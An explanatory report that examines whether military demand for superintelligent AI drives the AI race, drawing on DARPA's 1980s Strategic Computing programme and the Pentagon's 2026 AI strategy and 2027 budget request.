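# Military demand for superintelligent AI and its role in the AI race

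## What it would mean for militaries to want superintelligence

Armed forces have paid for research into artificial intelligence (AI) for decades. Since 2025 the US Department of Defense (commonly called the Pentagon, and now called the Department of War by the executive branch) has also bought general-purpose AI from the companies that make it. In *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, the RAND researcher Jim Mitre (2025) told a US Senate subcommittee that leading AI laboratories in the United States, China and elsewhere were "in hot pursuit" of AI that equals or surpasses human intelligence. Many people conclude from these facts that armed forces want superintelligent AI as a weapon, and that their demand drives companies and states to build it as fast as they can.

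If military demand for superintelligent AI sets the pace of the AI race, a government that wants to slow down could start with its own defence ministry, but cutting defence contracts would change little if the pace comes from commercial ambition instead. The claim that military demand sets the pace is hard to test as it stands, because both "superintelligent" and "demand" can mean several things.

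### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most intellectual tasks at least as well as skilled humans. U.S. Senator Mike Rounds used a similar definition in a July 2025 bill, *S. 2604*, which covers systems with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence "across most cognitive tasks". Mitre gave senators the hypothetical example of a company announcing that its next model can do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of humans. AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, plays Go better than any human but is not AGI because it can't do anything else.

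Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. A single system that did better physics than the leading physicists, wrote better software than any engineer and planned campaigns better than any general staff would qualify. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that it might be as far above humans as humans are above frogs or fieldmice, but describes it as still only a theoretical possibility. Some researchers expect it to follow soon after AGI, because an AGI could do AI research and each generation could speed up work on the next. The US federal government has adopted "Super Intelligence" as its label for AI in general, a change discussed in Terrill's *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (2026), so the term may have that broader meaning in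 official American documents.

Frontier models, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini, are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Experts have not settled on a more exact definition. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists several, including one that reserves the term for models that pose severe risks to public safety. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a workable rule, under which a system counts if its general performance is no more than a year behind the best. Under any such relative definition, a model can stop being a frontier model without changing, as better ones are released. A military that buys frontier models is buying the best models on sale, and may or may not also want superintelligence.

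In international relations, a security dilemma arises when one state's steps to protect itself make others feel threatened and respond in kind. Before the First World War, Germany enlarged its fleet, Britain saw a danger to its sea routes and built more battleships, and Germany took those ships as a reason to build more. The dilemma is worst when outsiders cannot tell offensive from defensive weapons and when attacking first gives an advantage. Outsiders may well be unable to tell offensive from defensive AI. Rendall and colleagues also point out that nobody can count AI capability the way one counts planes or missiles, so two governments may reach quite different views of who is ahead. An AI race is competition in which states or companies speed up because they fear that a rival will reach some capability first.

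A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on all others. The usual modern example is the American monopoly on atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, though this is open to dispute. In the comments under KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online reading-group post, one reader argued that the United States could have dominated the world had it bombed Soviet cities while it rebuilt its small stockpile. Another replied that the Soviet Union had just survived losing much of its territory and most of its manufacturing to Germany, so the loss of a few more cities would not have crippled it.

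A decisive military advantage is harder to gain today, because several states can retaliate with nuclear weapons. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper that argues against racing, notes that superintelligence would have to undermine that threat of retaliation before it gave anyone such an advantage. Reaching superintelligence first would not be enough either. According to *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, the outcome depends on the gap between rivals, so China is unlikely to lose its standing as a great power if its systems always stay nearly as good as American ones, even if the United States gets there first. The same analysis allows that a small lead could widen quickly once one side automates AI research.

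### The destructive uses people have in mind

Those who call superintelligence a weapon, as Leopold Aschenbrenner does in Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail*, tend to have four uses in mind:

- It could design new weapons, including biological ones and other weapons of mass destruction.
- It could attack computer networks so effectively that the victim could not strike back by the same means, which Mitre calls a "splendid first cyber strike".
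- It could disable a rival's nuclear forces, either by finding submarines and mobile missile launchers so that an attacker could destroy them or by making possible a missile defence that lets nothing through.
- It could run the mass production of drones, which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) imagines in the billions.

### Wishing, paying and using

"Military demand" can mean what armed forces ask for, what they pay others to develop, or what they buy and use once it exists. A request may appear in a speech, a strategy or a law, and it costs almost nothing. Funding development means paying for something that nobody can yet buy, so the state takes on part of the risk of failure. Buying an existing product pays a company for work it has already done. It may also encourage the company to build the next model, but only as any other customer's money would.

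American policy in December 2025 shows how much the three can differ. On 9 December the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website where troops, civilian employees and contractors can use commercial AI. Its first product was Google's Gemini for Government (Losey, *Pentagon Taps Google Gemini, Launches New Site to Boost AI Use*). The Pentagon was adopting an existing product, much like those any large employer might buy.

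Nine days later the annual defence law took effect. Section 1535, which the legal database AGORA reproduces as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), requires the Secretary of Defense to set up a committee of senior officers and officials. The committee must write policy for AI systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, including systems that approach or achieve AGI, and report to Congress by 31 January 2027. This is a formal plan for AGI in the armed forces, but the section provides no money to build AGI.

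Congress imposed the committee on the Pentagon, so the law is better evidence of what legislators wanted than of what generals wanted. Rounds's bill, from which much of the wording comes, would have had the committee consider "purchase commitments, financing arrangements, or loans or loan guarantees" as ways to pay for adopting AGI. A purchase commitment is a promise to buy something before it exists, and it is about the most direct way for a military to give a company a reason to build what the military wants. The enacted law omits this list and calls only for an estimate of broad resource requirements.

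Militaries can also use far less AI than they want. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, has said that the department historically under-deployed AI. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) connects this remark with the department's drive to put AI on every network. In August 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer described agencies that still fly aircraft designed in the 1950s as struggling to keep up with models whose capabilities multiply within months. A customer in that position may want much more from AI than it has, but it is not obviously setting the pace of AI development.

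### From demand to a race

Spelled out, the popular claim is a chain of four links:

1. Militaries want superintelligence.
2. Their demand changes what companies gain by building it.
3. Companies therefore move faster or take less care.
4. Rivals see this and respond.

The claim is true only if all four are. Any one of them could be true by itself, which is partly why the whole claim sounds more plausible than the evidence may warrant.

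The best evidence that militaries want superintelligence would be a requirement, budget line or research programme that asks for ability beyond the human level and names a military purpose. General enthusiasm for AI is much weaker evidence. The Department of War's *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance* promises the world's "undisputed AI-enabled fighting force", but this describes deployment, and a military could deploy AI everywhere without any of it being superintelligent. Requirements that stop at products already on sale would be evidence against military demand for superintelligence, as would plans that treat it only as an enemy capability to defend against. Section 1535 is mixed evidence, since Congress asked both for a strategy to adopt advanced AI and for ways to counter it. Secret budgets limit what anyone can conclude from a lack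 of public evidence. A military also has a reason not to care much about being first. Mitre told senators that, going by the history of military innovation, adopting a technology well matters more than making the initial breakthrough.

The claim that military demand leads to gains for companies would be stronger if defence contracts were large beside a company's other income, if payment depended on reaching some new level of ability, or if military interest brought favours such as lighter regulation or easier access to electricity. It would be weaker if defence income were trivial, or if companies had pursued the same goal before the military showed interest. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) judges that companies currently seem to have the strongest motivation to develop powerful AI in the United States, but it takes the Pentagon's awards to four of them, with a ceiling of $200 million, as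 a sign of real government interest. Some suppliers are also new to military work. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) distinguishes firms with a history of Pentagon contracts from firms with little experience of working with government at all.

Companies may even be the ones creating military demand. Rendall and colleagues observe that much of the lobbying behind the idea of a race with China comes from the technology industry, and they compare it with earlier exaggerations of foreign threats by groups that had privileged information and something to gain. If companies persuade militaries to want superintelligence, military demand at most amplifies an ambition that already existed.

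Companies' conduct can show whether they then hurry or grow careless. Shorter safety tests, earlier releases or weaker safeguards after a defence contract would support a link between military demand and haste, especially if people inside the company gave the military customer as the reason. The link would be less plausible if companies with no defence work sped up just as much, if a company turned down military terms, or if military buyers insisted on more testing than civilian ones do. Rendall and colleagues explain that a race would be dangerous because it would leave less time for research on alignment (making AI pursue the goals its makers intend), draw money away from safety work and encourage secrecy. But this reasoning applies to any race, including one between two companies competing for office customers, so a rushed release is not in itself evidence of military influence.

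Rivals' responses should show up in budgets and planning documents. The claim would fit a rival that cited an American programme and then raised its own spending, but not one that kept to its earlier course or invested mainly for economic reasons. AlphaGo complicates this test because it came from a commercial laboratory and played a board game, yet Chinese military researchers consistently connected DeepMind's abilities with American power more broadly, according to research quoted in *Demonstrating Restraint*. A rival's military can evidently treat civilian AI as a strategic signal, so the fourth link might hold even without the first three.

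It is also unclear whether China is racing. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they doubt that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, at least judging by what it says and does in public. They add that the United States has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip exports, which fits poorly with a determined American effort to race. They worry that China may feel compelled to start racing if Americans keep insisting that a race is under way. Mitre made the related point to the Senate that what states believe about AGI could become as critical as the technology itself.

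### Why the United States and China

Most of the evidence comes from the United States and China because nearly all frontier models do. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a paper on export controls, uses "producer states" to mean, in practice, these two countries, and notes that frontier models currently cost too much for most states to replicate. The middle of the chain is about how companies react to military customers, and there is little of this to observe in a country without frontier companies. The American record is fuller because Congress publishes its bills, budgets and testimony, while the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, discloses much less.

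Russia has used AI in disinformation campaigns and, like China, sees AI as a way to offset American military power, according to *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms*. Ukraine, Turkey and Iran have become known for cheap drones.

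## DARPA's Strategic Computing program, 1983–1993

In 1983 the Pentagon's research agency, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), set out to pay universities and companies to invent machine intelligence. Nobody yet sold anything comparable to the Google product that allowed the Pentagon to open GenAI.mil in December 2025. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) puts the cost at an extra $1 billion of computer research over ten years. The US Department of Commerce estimated in 1994 that the entire world market for AI systems was worth about $900 million. Roland and Shiman began their book under contract to DARPA, but the agency later withdrew its support and never gave them the full access to records it had promised.

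The idea came from Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office and had helped design the Internet's protocols. Kahn thought three fields were ready for rapid progress: computer chips, machines with many processors working in parallel, and AI. He also wanted to restore funding for university research after the lean 1970s. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, liked the proposal but insisted that it name military uses and dates. Kahn objected that nobody could know the results of basic research in advance, and compared the demand to asking the explorers Lewis and Clark to describe what they would find. Cooper won the argument, and the final plan centred on three military demonstration projects.

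DARPA wanted machines that could see, understand speech, plan and reason somewhat as people do. An early draft of its plan used the term "Super Intelligent Computers", but DARPA did not mean superintelligence. In the published plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), it hoped to give an unmanned vehicle vision and movement "at the very least, analogous to those found in lower animals".

### Japan, the Soviet Union and Congress

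In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced a ten-year project to build a "Fifth Generation" of computers capable of human intelligence. Kahn used this project as the main justification for his first written proposal, in September 1982. He argued that Japan had overtaken the United States in memory chips within a decade and that AI was "the last bastion of U.S. leadership in the computer field". In his draft of May 1983 he replaced Japan with the Soviet Union as the threat, although he still called the work "a fifth generation activity". The three fields of research hardly changed between the two documents, which suggests that Kahn chose them before he decided which rival to cite.

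The executive summary of the published plan names no rival country. It promises new defences against "massed forces", which would have made most readers in 1983 think of the Soviet army.

Japan was the more useful rival to cite in Congress. Edward Feigenbaum, an AI researcher whose work DARPA had long funded, had just published a book with Pamela McCorduck warning that Japan was about to dominate AI, and repeated the warning to a House committee. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a leading staff member of the House Armed Services Committee, told Cooper that DARPA seemed indifferent to the Japanese threat. Cooper had asked for $50 million for the first year, and Battista recommended spending substantially more. President Reagan signed the law that funded the program on 8 December 1983.

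Cooper and Kahn did not believe the warning themselves. Both had visited Japan and concluded that the Japanese were far behind and on the wrong technical path. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," Cooper later admitted, and he said he had made the trip specifically to gather material for this argument. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* attributes much of Cooper's success as a salesman to his willingness to name specific uses. Roland and Shiman judge that the argument about Japan did the most to sell the programme to Congress.

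Not everyone was pretending. Michael Dertouzos, who ran the computer science laboratory at MIT, was alarmed enough to write to the presidents of computer companies, though his laboratory also stood to gain from new federal money. The companies that Cooper visited were cool towards the plan. He thought they lacked vision, but several were already pooling their research in response to Japan, and they may simply have disliked working with the government. The armed services had not asked for the programme either. The push came from DARPA's managers and the professors they funded, two groups that overlapped so much that the AI pioneer Allen Newell could say of Kahn's office, "The guys who ran IPTO were ourselves." (IPTO was the office's acronym.)

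### Planned and actual spending

DARPA expected to spend about $600 million in the first five years and gave a breakdown for the first three, in millions of dollars:

| | 1984 | 1985 | 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military applications | 6 | 15 | 27 |
| Chips, computer designs and AI software | 26 | 50 | 83 |
| Shared tools and networks | 16 | 27 | 36 |
| Programme support | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 50 | 95 | 150 |

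Only about 16 percent of this money was for the military projects that had helped to sell the plan, although DARPA expected their share to grow later. By the end of 1985 the agency had spent more than $100 million on 92 projects at 60 institutions. The eventual $1 billion averaged roughly $100 million a year, a little under the $120 million a year planned for the first five years. This was more than Kahn's office had spent in its first two decades. The annual average was still less than 1 percent of the Pentagon's yearly research and development budget, which was $15.3 billion in 1981.

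### The computer scientists' objections

The best-organised critics were Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), a group that grew out of an electronic discussion about nuclear war at a Xerox research centre in California. Its members argued that the military projects steered the whole programme towards "killer robots", so even people working on chip design or theories of cognition would end up contributing to machines that killed without human direction. They warned that an unmanned scout vehicle could easily become a robot tank, and asked who would write its rules of engagement and how it would recognise friendly troops, or children in its path.

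The program's critics worried most about nuclear weapons. In March 1983 Reagan had announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down Soviet missiles, and many people suspected that Strategic Computing was a cover for it. A missile defence might have to act before any president could decide, and critics argued that nobody knew how to write such complex software without errors. Severo Ornstein of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility described AI as "full of false promises and hype" and feared that the military would trust it anyway.

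DARPA had conceded part of this in its plan. It expected that a defence against nuclear missiles would have to rely almost entirely on automated systems, and it acknowledged that commanders were uneasy about autonomous weapons when the rules of engagement might change quickly. It justified going ahead on grounds of deterrence, arguing that a major war would become less likely if smarter weapons let a smaller force hold off a larger one. This argument does not address the worry about accidents, and Cooper did little better when Senators Paul Tsongas and Joseph Biden asked him whether a president would have time to make an informed decision about firing missile defences. He dismissed the question as hypothetical, and Biden replied that he did not want the missile defence programme "in the hands of a man like you".

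Cooper doubted that missile defence would work and moved as much of DARPA's research on it as he could to a separate office. CPSR's campaign did not stop Strategic Computing, and Roland and Shiman think the campaign even improved the programme's standing inside the Pentagon.

Two members of a panel that the Pentagon had asked to study military uses of the new computers objected more quietly. Frederick Brooks, who had led software development for IBM's System/360, and Robert Everett, who had helped to build the country's computerised air defence network, doubted that AI was as ready as DARPA claimed. Everett thought the military needed a better understanding of its problems more than it needed computing power. Brooks feared "wasting a generation of our brightest young scientists" on problems that were not ripe. The panel reported in December 1984, a year after Congress had approved the money.

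### The three demonstration projects

DARPA chose one project for each of the main services. *Computer technology*, a review of the programme's history in Issues in Science and Technology, describes the projects as "intended to appeal to the military services", which does not imply that the services had asked for them.

The Army's project was an autonomous land vehicle. DARPA wanted a robot scout that could plan a route, drive up to 50 kilometres cross-country at up to 60 kilometres an hour, identify targets and report back. DARPA estimated that the vision system would need to run 10 to 100 billion instructions a second, when the most powerful conventional computers managed 30 to 40 million. The hardware also had to fit into 15 cubic feet.

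The aerospace company Martin Marietta won the main contract in August 1984, for $10.6 million. The following May, its eight-wheeled vehicle followed a road for about a kilometre in just under 18 minutes, a slow walking pace. Shadows, dirt on the tarmac and low autumn sun glinting off pebbles all caused it errors. The engineers found that no single program could follow every kind of road. One relied on the ground being flat, and another coped with hills but failed on curves.

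The vehicle had improved a lot by the summer of 1987, when it became the first of its kind to choose its own route across open country, driving around gullies, bushes and rocks. In November it averaged 14 kilometres an hour on a road and steered around plastic bins. A review panel arrived the next day, and one of its members, Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon University, complained that the work was "too much demo-driven". Martin Marietta had to give so many public demonstrations that it looked for existing techniques and avoided risky new ones from the university laboratories. The Army had never shown much interest, and one officer pointed out that a huge, slow vehicle painted white would be an easy target. DARPA dropped the remaining goals and cancelled the project in April 1988, after spending more than $13 million on the first phase alone.

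Cooper had expected demanding military projects to drive the research. In this case the deadlines seem to have slowed it, which is some evidence against the idea that urgent military demand speeds up AI progress.

The Air Force's project, the Pilot's Associate, was meant to relieve a combat pilot of routine work, warn of threats and failing equipment, suggest tactics, and understand spoken requests in a noisy cockpit. It would consist of five cooperating expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. DARPA estimated that monitoring an aircraft's basic systems alone could take several thousand rules, processed perhaps 100 times faster than was possible in 1983. The Air Force was a willing partner; its laboratories did most of the planning, and experienced flight crews advised on the prototypes. The clearest technical gain was in speech recognition, which met its numerical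 targets and became part of the project.

For the Navy, DARPA proposed a battle management system that would infer an enemy's intentions, simulate possible responses, explain which looked best and draft the operational plan. One version went aboard an aircraft carrier, and the other served the Pacific Fleet's headquarters at Pearl Harbor. Developers there set up a test system near the command centre, gave it the same data the headquarters received, and improved it using naval officers' feedback. One component tracked the readiness of ships and helped assign them.

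The test system helped headquarters staff assign ships. It was far from a machine that could think, but the headquarters came to use it as if it were a finished product. Roland and Shiman rate it the most successful of the original projects. The Navy had set the requirements itself and worked closely with the developers throughout.

### From machine intelligence to fast computers

By the early 1990s DARPA had given up machine intelligence as the program's goal. It kept the parts that had worked best, mainly the research on fast parallel computers, and renamed them "high performance computing".

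Faster computers had helped some kinds of AI much more than others. They improved speech recognition but helped vision least, because computers could now take in images quickly but researchers still had no method for interpreting them as quickly and accurately as a person does. DARPA had also wanted a general expert system that anyone could adapt to a new subject, but its contractors never produced one that worked well enough, so useful expert systems still had to be custom-built. The new computers were better suited to numerical calculations, which Kahn had warned in 1983 were much easier to divide among many processors than the symbolic reasoning on which AI then depended. Scientists with large calculations could therefore use the machines immediately.

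The goal may have been out of reach however much DARPA spent. One estimate cited by Roland and Shiman is that the human brain performs 10<sup>18</sup> arithmetic operations a second, about 50 billion times as many as the 2 × 10<sup>7</sup> of a late-1970s computer. Such estimates are very rough, but Kahn was promising improvements of only a thousand to ten thousand times. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of the same history, also suggests that many of the programme's goals were premature.

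DARPA had a billion dollars and a rival to point to, but it could not buy a capability that the science did not yet support. Some of the work it funded was useful later. Carnegie Mellon kept improving a self-driving van built under the programme, and a successor based on an Army truck eventually reached 62 miles an hour on the highway. The Pentagon returned to robot vehicles in the early 1990s, this time with the Army's full backing.

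Meanwhile, civilian customers were changing computing far more than DARPA was. Kahn had planned his programme just as the personal computer was coming onto the market, and he did not foresee how much it would matter. Most computer professionals, including those around DARPA, looked down on personal computers. Competition to sell them later led companies to spend far more on research and development than the billion dollars spent on Strategic Computing.

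## The Pentagon's AI strategy and its 2027 budget request

In the 1980s DARPA paid researchers to develop AI that no company yet sold. By 2026 companies were selling more capable AI than most of the armed forces were using, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted the military to catch up. His orders, his department's 2027 budget request and the systems American forces used in the war with Iran are the best public evidence of what kind of AI the US military wants.

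### The January 2026 memorandum

On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026) issued *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, a six-page memorandum from Hegseth to senior commanders and officials. He told them to build an "AI-first" force. Rather than only add AI to existing work, staff were to ask how they would have designed each procedure if "current AI technology" had existed at the time, and then redesign it accordingly. His standard was AI already on the market, which suggests that the department had yet to make full use of what it could already buy.

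Hegseth named seven "pace-setting projects", each under a single leader who would report progress every month:

| Project | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Elite units and technology companies try out new ways of fighting with and against AI |
| Agent Network | AI agents help to manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes |
| Ender's Foundry | Faster and better simulations of combat |
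| Open Arsenal | Turning technical intelligence into weapons within hours |
| Project Grant | Replacing fixed deterrent postures with "dynamic pressure", which the public text does not explain |
| GenAI.mil | Commercial AI models for all three million military and civilian staff |
| Enterprise Agents | AI agents for office work |

He gave each project six months, until 9 July, to show a first result to its intended users. Every service, regional command and defence agency had 30 days to pick at least three more projects of its own. Offices that refused a request for data had seven days to justify the refusal. Exercises that made no serious use of AI risked losing funding.

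The most important deadline for AI companies covers the latest models, which Hegseth wanted running on military systems within 30 days of their public release. He made this a "primary procurement criterion". A company meets it by quickly delivering models it has already released publicly, and gains nothing extra for reaching a new level of ability. The rule may still favour companies that release often, because a supplier whose models fall behind would presumably lose military users to competitors. Officials also had 180 days to add a term to every AI contract allowing the military to put the product to "any lawful use".

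Thirty days leaves little time for the military's own testing. Hegseth listed "test and evaluation" among the "blockers" to eliminate, alongside contracting and hiring rules, and set up a monthly board that can waive any requirement not fixed in law. He also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not explain whether "alignment" referred to AI systems or to agreement between offices, which officials also call alignment. Either way, he was telling his staff to put speed first. This is evidence that military competition encourages haste in installing models at the Pentagon, though not that it makes companies build them sooner.

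Hegseth described military AI as a race several times. He used the phrase "AI arms race" once, when telling programme managers to buy systems whose parts they can replace as quickly as commercial products change. He named no rival country in the public text. He wanted to extend a lead in "integrating this technology", and he described the race as "fueled by the accelerating pace of commercial AI innovation". In his account, companies set the pace and the military tries to keep up, which is nearly the opposite of the popular claim that the military drives the race. He planned to rely on the "hundreds of billions" that private investors were already putting into AI.

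The words "artificial general intelligence" and "superintelligence" do not appear in the public text. But Hegseth attached a classified annex and ordered his staff to speed up the "special initiatives" in it, so there could be a secret requirement for more advanced AI. He did not mention the committee on AGI that Congress had required him three weeks earlier to set up.

President Trump repeated the demand for speed in June 2026 with National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, in which he told the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's client note *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), the Pentagon will also update its main policy on autonomous weapons, possibly radically.

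### What the 2027 request would buy

In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $1.45 trillion for the fiscal year that began on 1 October. Most press reports put the figure at $1.5 trillion, probably because they include defence work in other departments, such as nuclear weapons programmes. About $1.1 trillion of the request would come through the ordinary annual budget. The other $350 billion depends on a reconciliation bill, a budget bill that the Senate can pass by simple majority.

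Nearly all the new money for drones and AI is in that second part. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) groups it under "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy":

| Item | Request ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| Drones and defences against drones | 53.6 |
| AI computing infrastructure | 46.0 |
| "AI-enabled deterrence" (details classified) | 2.4 |
| Extra money for the pace-setting projects | 0.5 |
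| Total | 102.5 |

#### Drones

The drone money attracted the most attention because it would grow so fast. It would go to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which took over a Biden-era effort to buy thousands of cheap drones. With another $1 billion from the ordinary budget, the group would receive $54.6 billion, about 240 times the $225.9 million it had in 2026, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*. That is about 3.6 percent of the $1.5 trillion request. Some reports put the share at 15 percent, possibly because they divided the drone money by the $350 billion for reconciliation alone.

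Very little of the $53.6 billion is for making machines more intelligent. The Department of War wants $16.9 billion to buy unmanned air, land and sea vehicles, and $14.4 billion to defend more than 250 sites and other targets against enemy drones. It wants $13.5 billion for a supply network that can keep drones operating under attack, and $4.3 billion to train people and units. The remaining $4.5 billion, about 8 percent, is for software that lets many machines work together on a commander's general instructions. This software is hard to build, but it does not need to be able to do physics or write legislation.

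The prices also suggest that the military is interested in quantity. The Army plans to buy about 340,000 small drones over two years for $1 billion, according to *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026). That is roughly $2,900 per drone, which leaves little for expensive onboard computing. Hegseth expects to field "hundreds of thousands of one-way attack systems" within a year and millions later.

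Hegseth is also reorganising the armed forces around these weapons. On 30 September 2026 he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon hopes to establish it by October 2027, if Congress passes the necessary law. Hegseth justified the command by citing the war in Ukraine, which he thought showed the need to adapt quickly. A general who drew that lesson would want drones that engineers can modify within days, but would have no particular use for superintelligent AI.

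#### Computing for AI

The $46 billion for infrastructure is more relevant to frontier models. The Pentagon buys graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run most AI, in small, unconnected clusters. It considers this wasteful and wants large government-owned computing centres instead, plus some owned and operated by contractors. It also wants portable equipment for troops in the field. DefenseScoop quotes budget officials who plan an "initial fleet" of advanced GPUs and AI supercomputers for newly built data centres.

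The money would be spread over several years. Edwards (2026), in *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization*, reports a $29.5 billion request for AI supercomputing in 2027. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request* lists $4.2 billion for buying equipment, a budget line that received no funding in either of the two previous years. Both sums are probably part of the $46 billion.

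Whether this counts as funding frontier AI development depends on how the Pentagon would use the computers. The plan is mostly described as running AI for commanders around the world, but it also includes a "strategic training core". Training could mean adapting a commercial model to classified data, which takes a small fraction of the computing needed to build one, or it could mean building a frontier model from scratch, which the Pentagon now relies on companies to do. The public budget papers do not show which is planned, and they contain no required level of ability for the resulting models. Someone who believes the military wants superintelligence could reasonably cite this item as their first piece of evidence.

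Even if the project only ran existing models, an order of this size would benefit chipmakers and data centre builders, and it might make further investment in computing look safer. But AI companies had already attracted the hundreds of billions that Hegseth hoped to draw on, so the order would add to an expansion that was well under way.

The smallest item in the table, $500 million for pace-setting projects, is the easiest to connect with the January strategy. It would fund automation in cyber operations, intelligence reporting, manufacturing and maintenance. The money would add to the projects' existing funding, but it is too little for a crash programme and less than the $870 million the same request sets aside for school vouchers for military families.

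#### AI's share of the defence budget

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who studies military AI, estimates that AI makes up about 1 percent of defence spending. The 2027 request would raise this share considerably. The AI items in the table, excluding drones, total $48.9 billion, or 3.4 percent of the $1.45 trillion request. This overstates the annual share because the Pentagon would spend the infrastructure money over several years.

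Greenberg Traurig's *Understanding the President’s FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War* lists $58.5 billion for AI and the networks that link commanders across the services. Excluding the $46 billion for infrastructure leaves $12.5 billion, or about 1.1 percent of the ordinary budget. This is close to Scharre's estimate, although the count is broader and includes command networks that are only partly AI. AI would therefore remain a small share of military spending unless Congress passed the reconciliation bill.

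### What Congress has done

Jules Hurst, the acting head of the Pentagon's budget office, told reporters that drones were in the reconciliation request because the department would have more freedom over when to spend the money, the increase was meant to happen only once, and the technology was changing quickly. Breaking Defense was already calling the decision a gamble in the spring, because Republicans might lose control of part of Congress in the November elections.

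Republicans had approved little of what the Pentagon wanted before they lost both chambers of Congress. *Trump pushes $350B military bill* (Mesa, 2026) reports that the House adopted a budget plan with $60 billion for defence by two votes, but the Senate did not vote on one before the elections. On 12 November Trump urged Republican senators to pass the full $350 billion before Democrats took over in January. Hegseth called that sum the "minimum", but *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package* (Rainey, 2026) reports that some Pentagon officials were already working with congressional committees on a smaller budget.

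Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said more bluntly that a $350 billion bill was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026), and that any smaller bill would have to fill the gap left by operations in Venezuela and Iran. Under such a bill, AI data centres would have to compete with replacement missiles for funding.

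In October, Hegseth had asked for roughly $50 billion for the drones through reconciliation. Oliverio describes this as separate from the 2027 request, but the department's budget overview includes $53.6 billion for drones in the reconciliation part of the 2027 request, so both requests were most likely for the same money.

In November Republican senators proposed to save part of the plan by funding it through the ordinary budget. Their bill, summarized in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, would move nearly $69 billion of the reconciliation request there. From this money the drone group would get an additional $3 billion, less than 6 percent of what the Pentagon had sought for it through reconciliation. The senators were much more generous with munitions, at $47.2 billion, after the fighting in 2026 had shown how low American stocks were.

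The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* also objects to one-time funding on principle. It argues that companies invest in research and new factories when they can count on steady orders, which a single large payment does not offer. Almost a year after Congress passed the previous reconciliation law, the Pentagon had committed only half of the law's defence money. The senators were thinking mainly of missiles, but their argument applies at least as well to AI companies, which would be unwise to plan a new generation of models around $46 billion that Congress will probably not approve in full.

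Ordinary AI software has also lacked funding. In June the White House asked for $67.1 billion in emergency defence funding, mostly because of the war with Iran. The request came within weeks of two presidential orders to move faster, but it included no dedicated money for the AI software that Trump had just ordered the military to adopt. The closest item was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy", without further detail. Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon’s AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, explains that commands usually buy such software from the same accounts that pay for training and maintenance, and the war had drained them. Lackey works for Onebrief, which sells AI planning software to the military, and he openly wants Congress to fund more of it, but the omission is a matter of record.

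### The "Super Intelligence" label

In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official letters, websites, reports and job titles. He and his staff suggested that the new term would commit the government to developing the technology as fast as possible to compete with foreign rivals. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, which runs AI projects across the department, was accordingly renamed the Super Intelligence Office in November.

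The order did not change existing AI regulations, which in many cases would take an act of Congress, and it did not mark a technical advance, as Vincent (2026) points out in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*. The office's programmes, partnerships and requests for bids continued as before. Its head, Cameron Stanley, called the new name "a clear signal of where the Department of War is going". This was the closest the Pentagon came to presenting superintelligence as a goal. Some experts told Terrill that the term was more aspirational than accurate.

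The office became less open around the same time. Its redesigned website names only Stanley and a deputy, where earlier versions listed other officials. Pentagon spokespeople would not tell Vincent who was running Maven, the department's best-known AI system. An anonymous source said the colonel in charge had left and several other senior posts were vacant. Former officials worried that troops and Congress would no longer know who was responsible for the AI they depend on.

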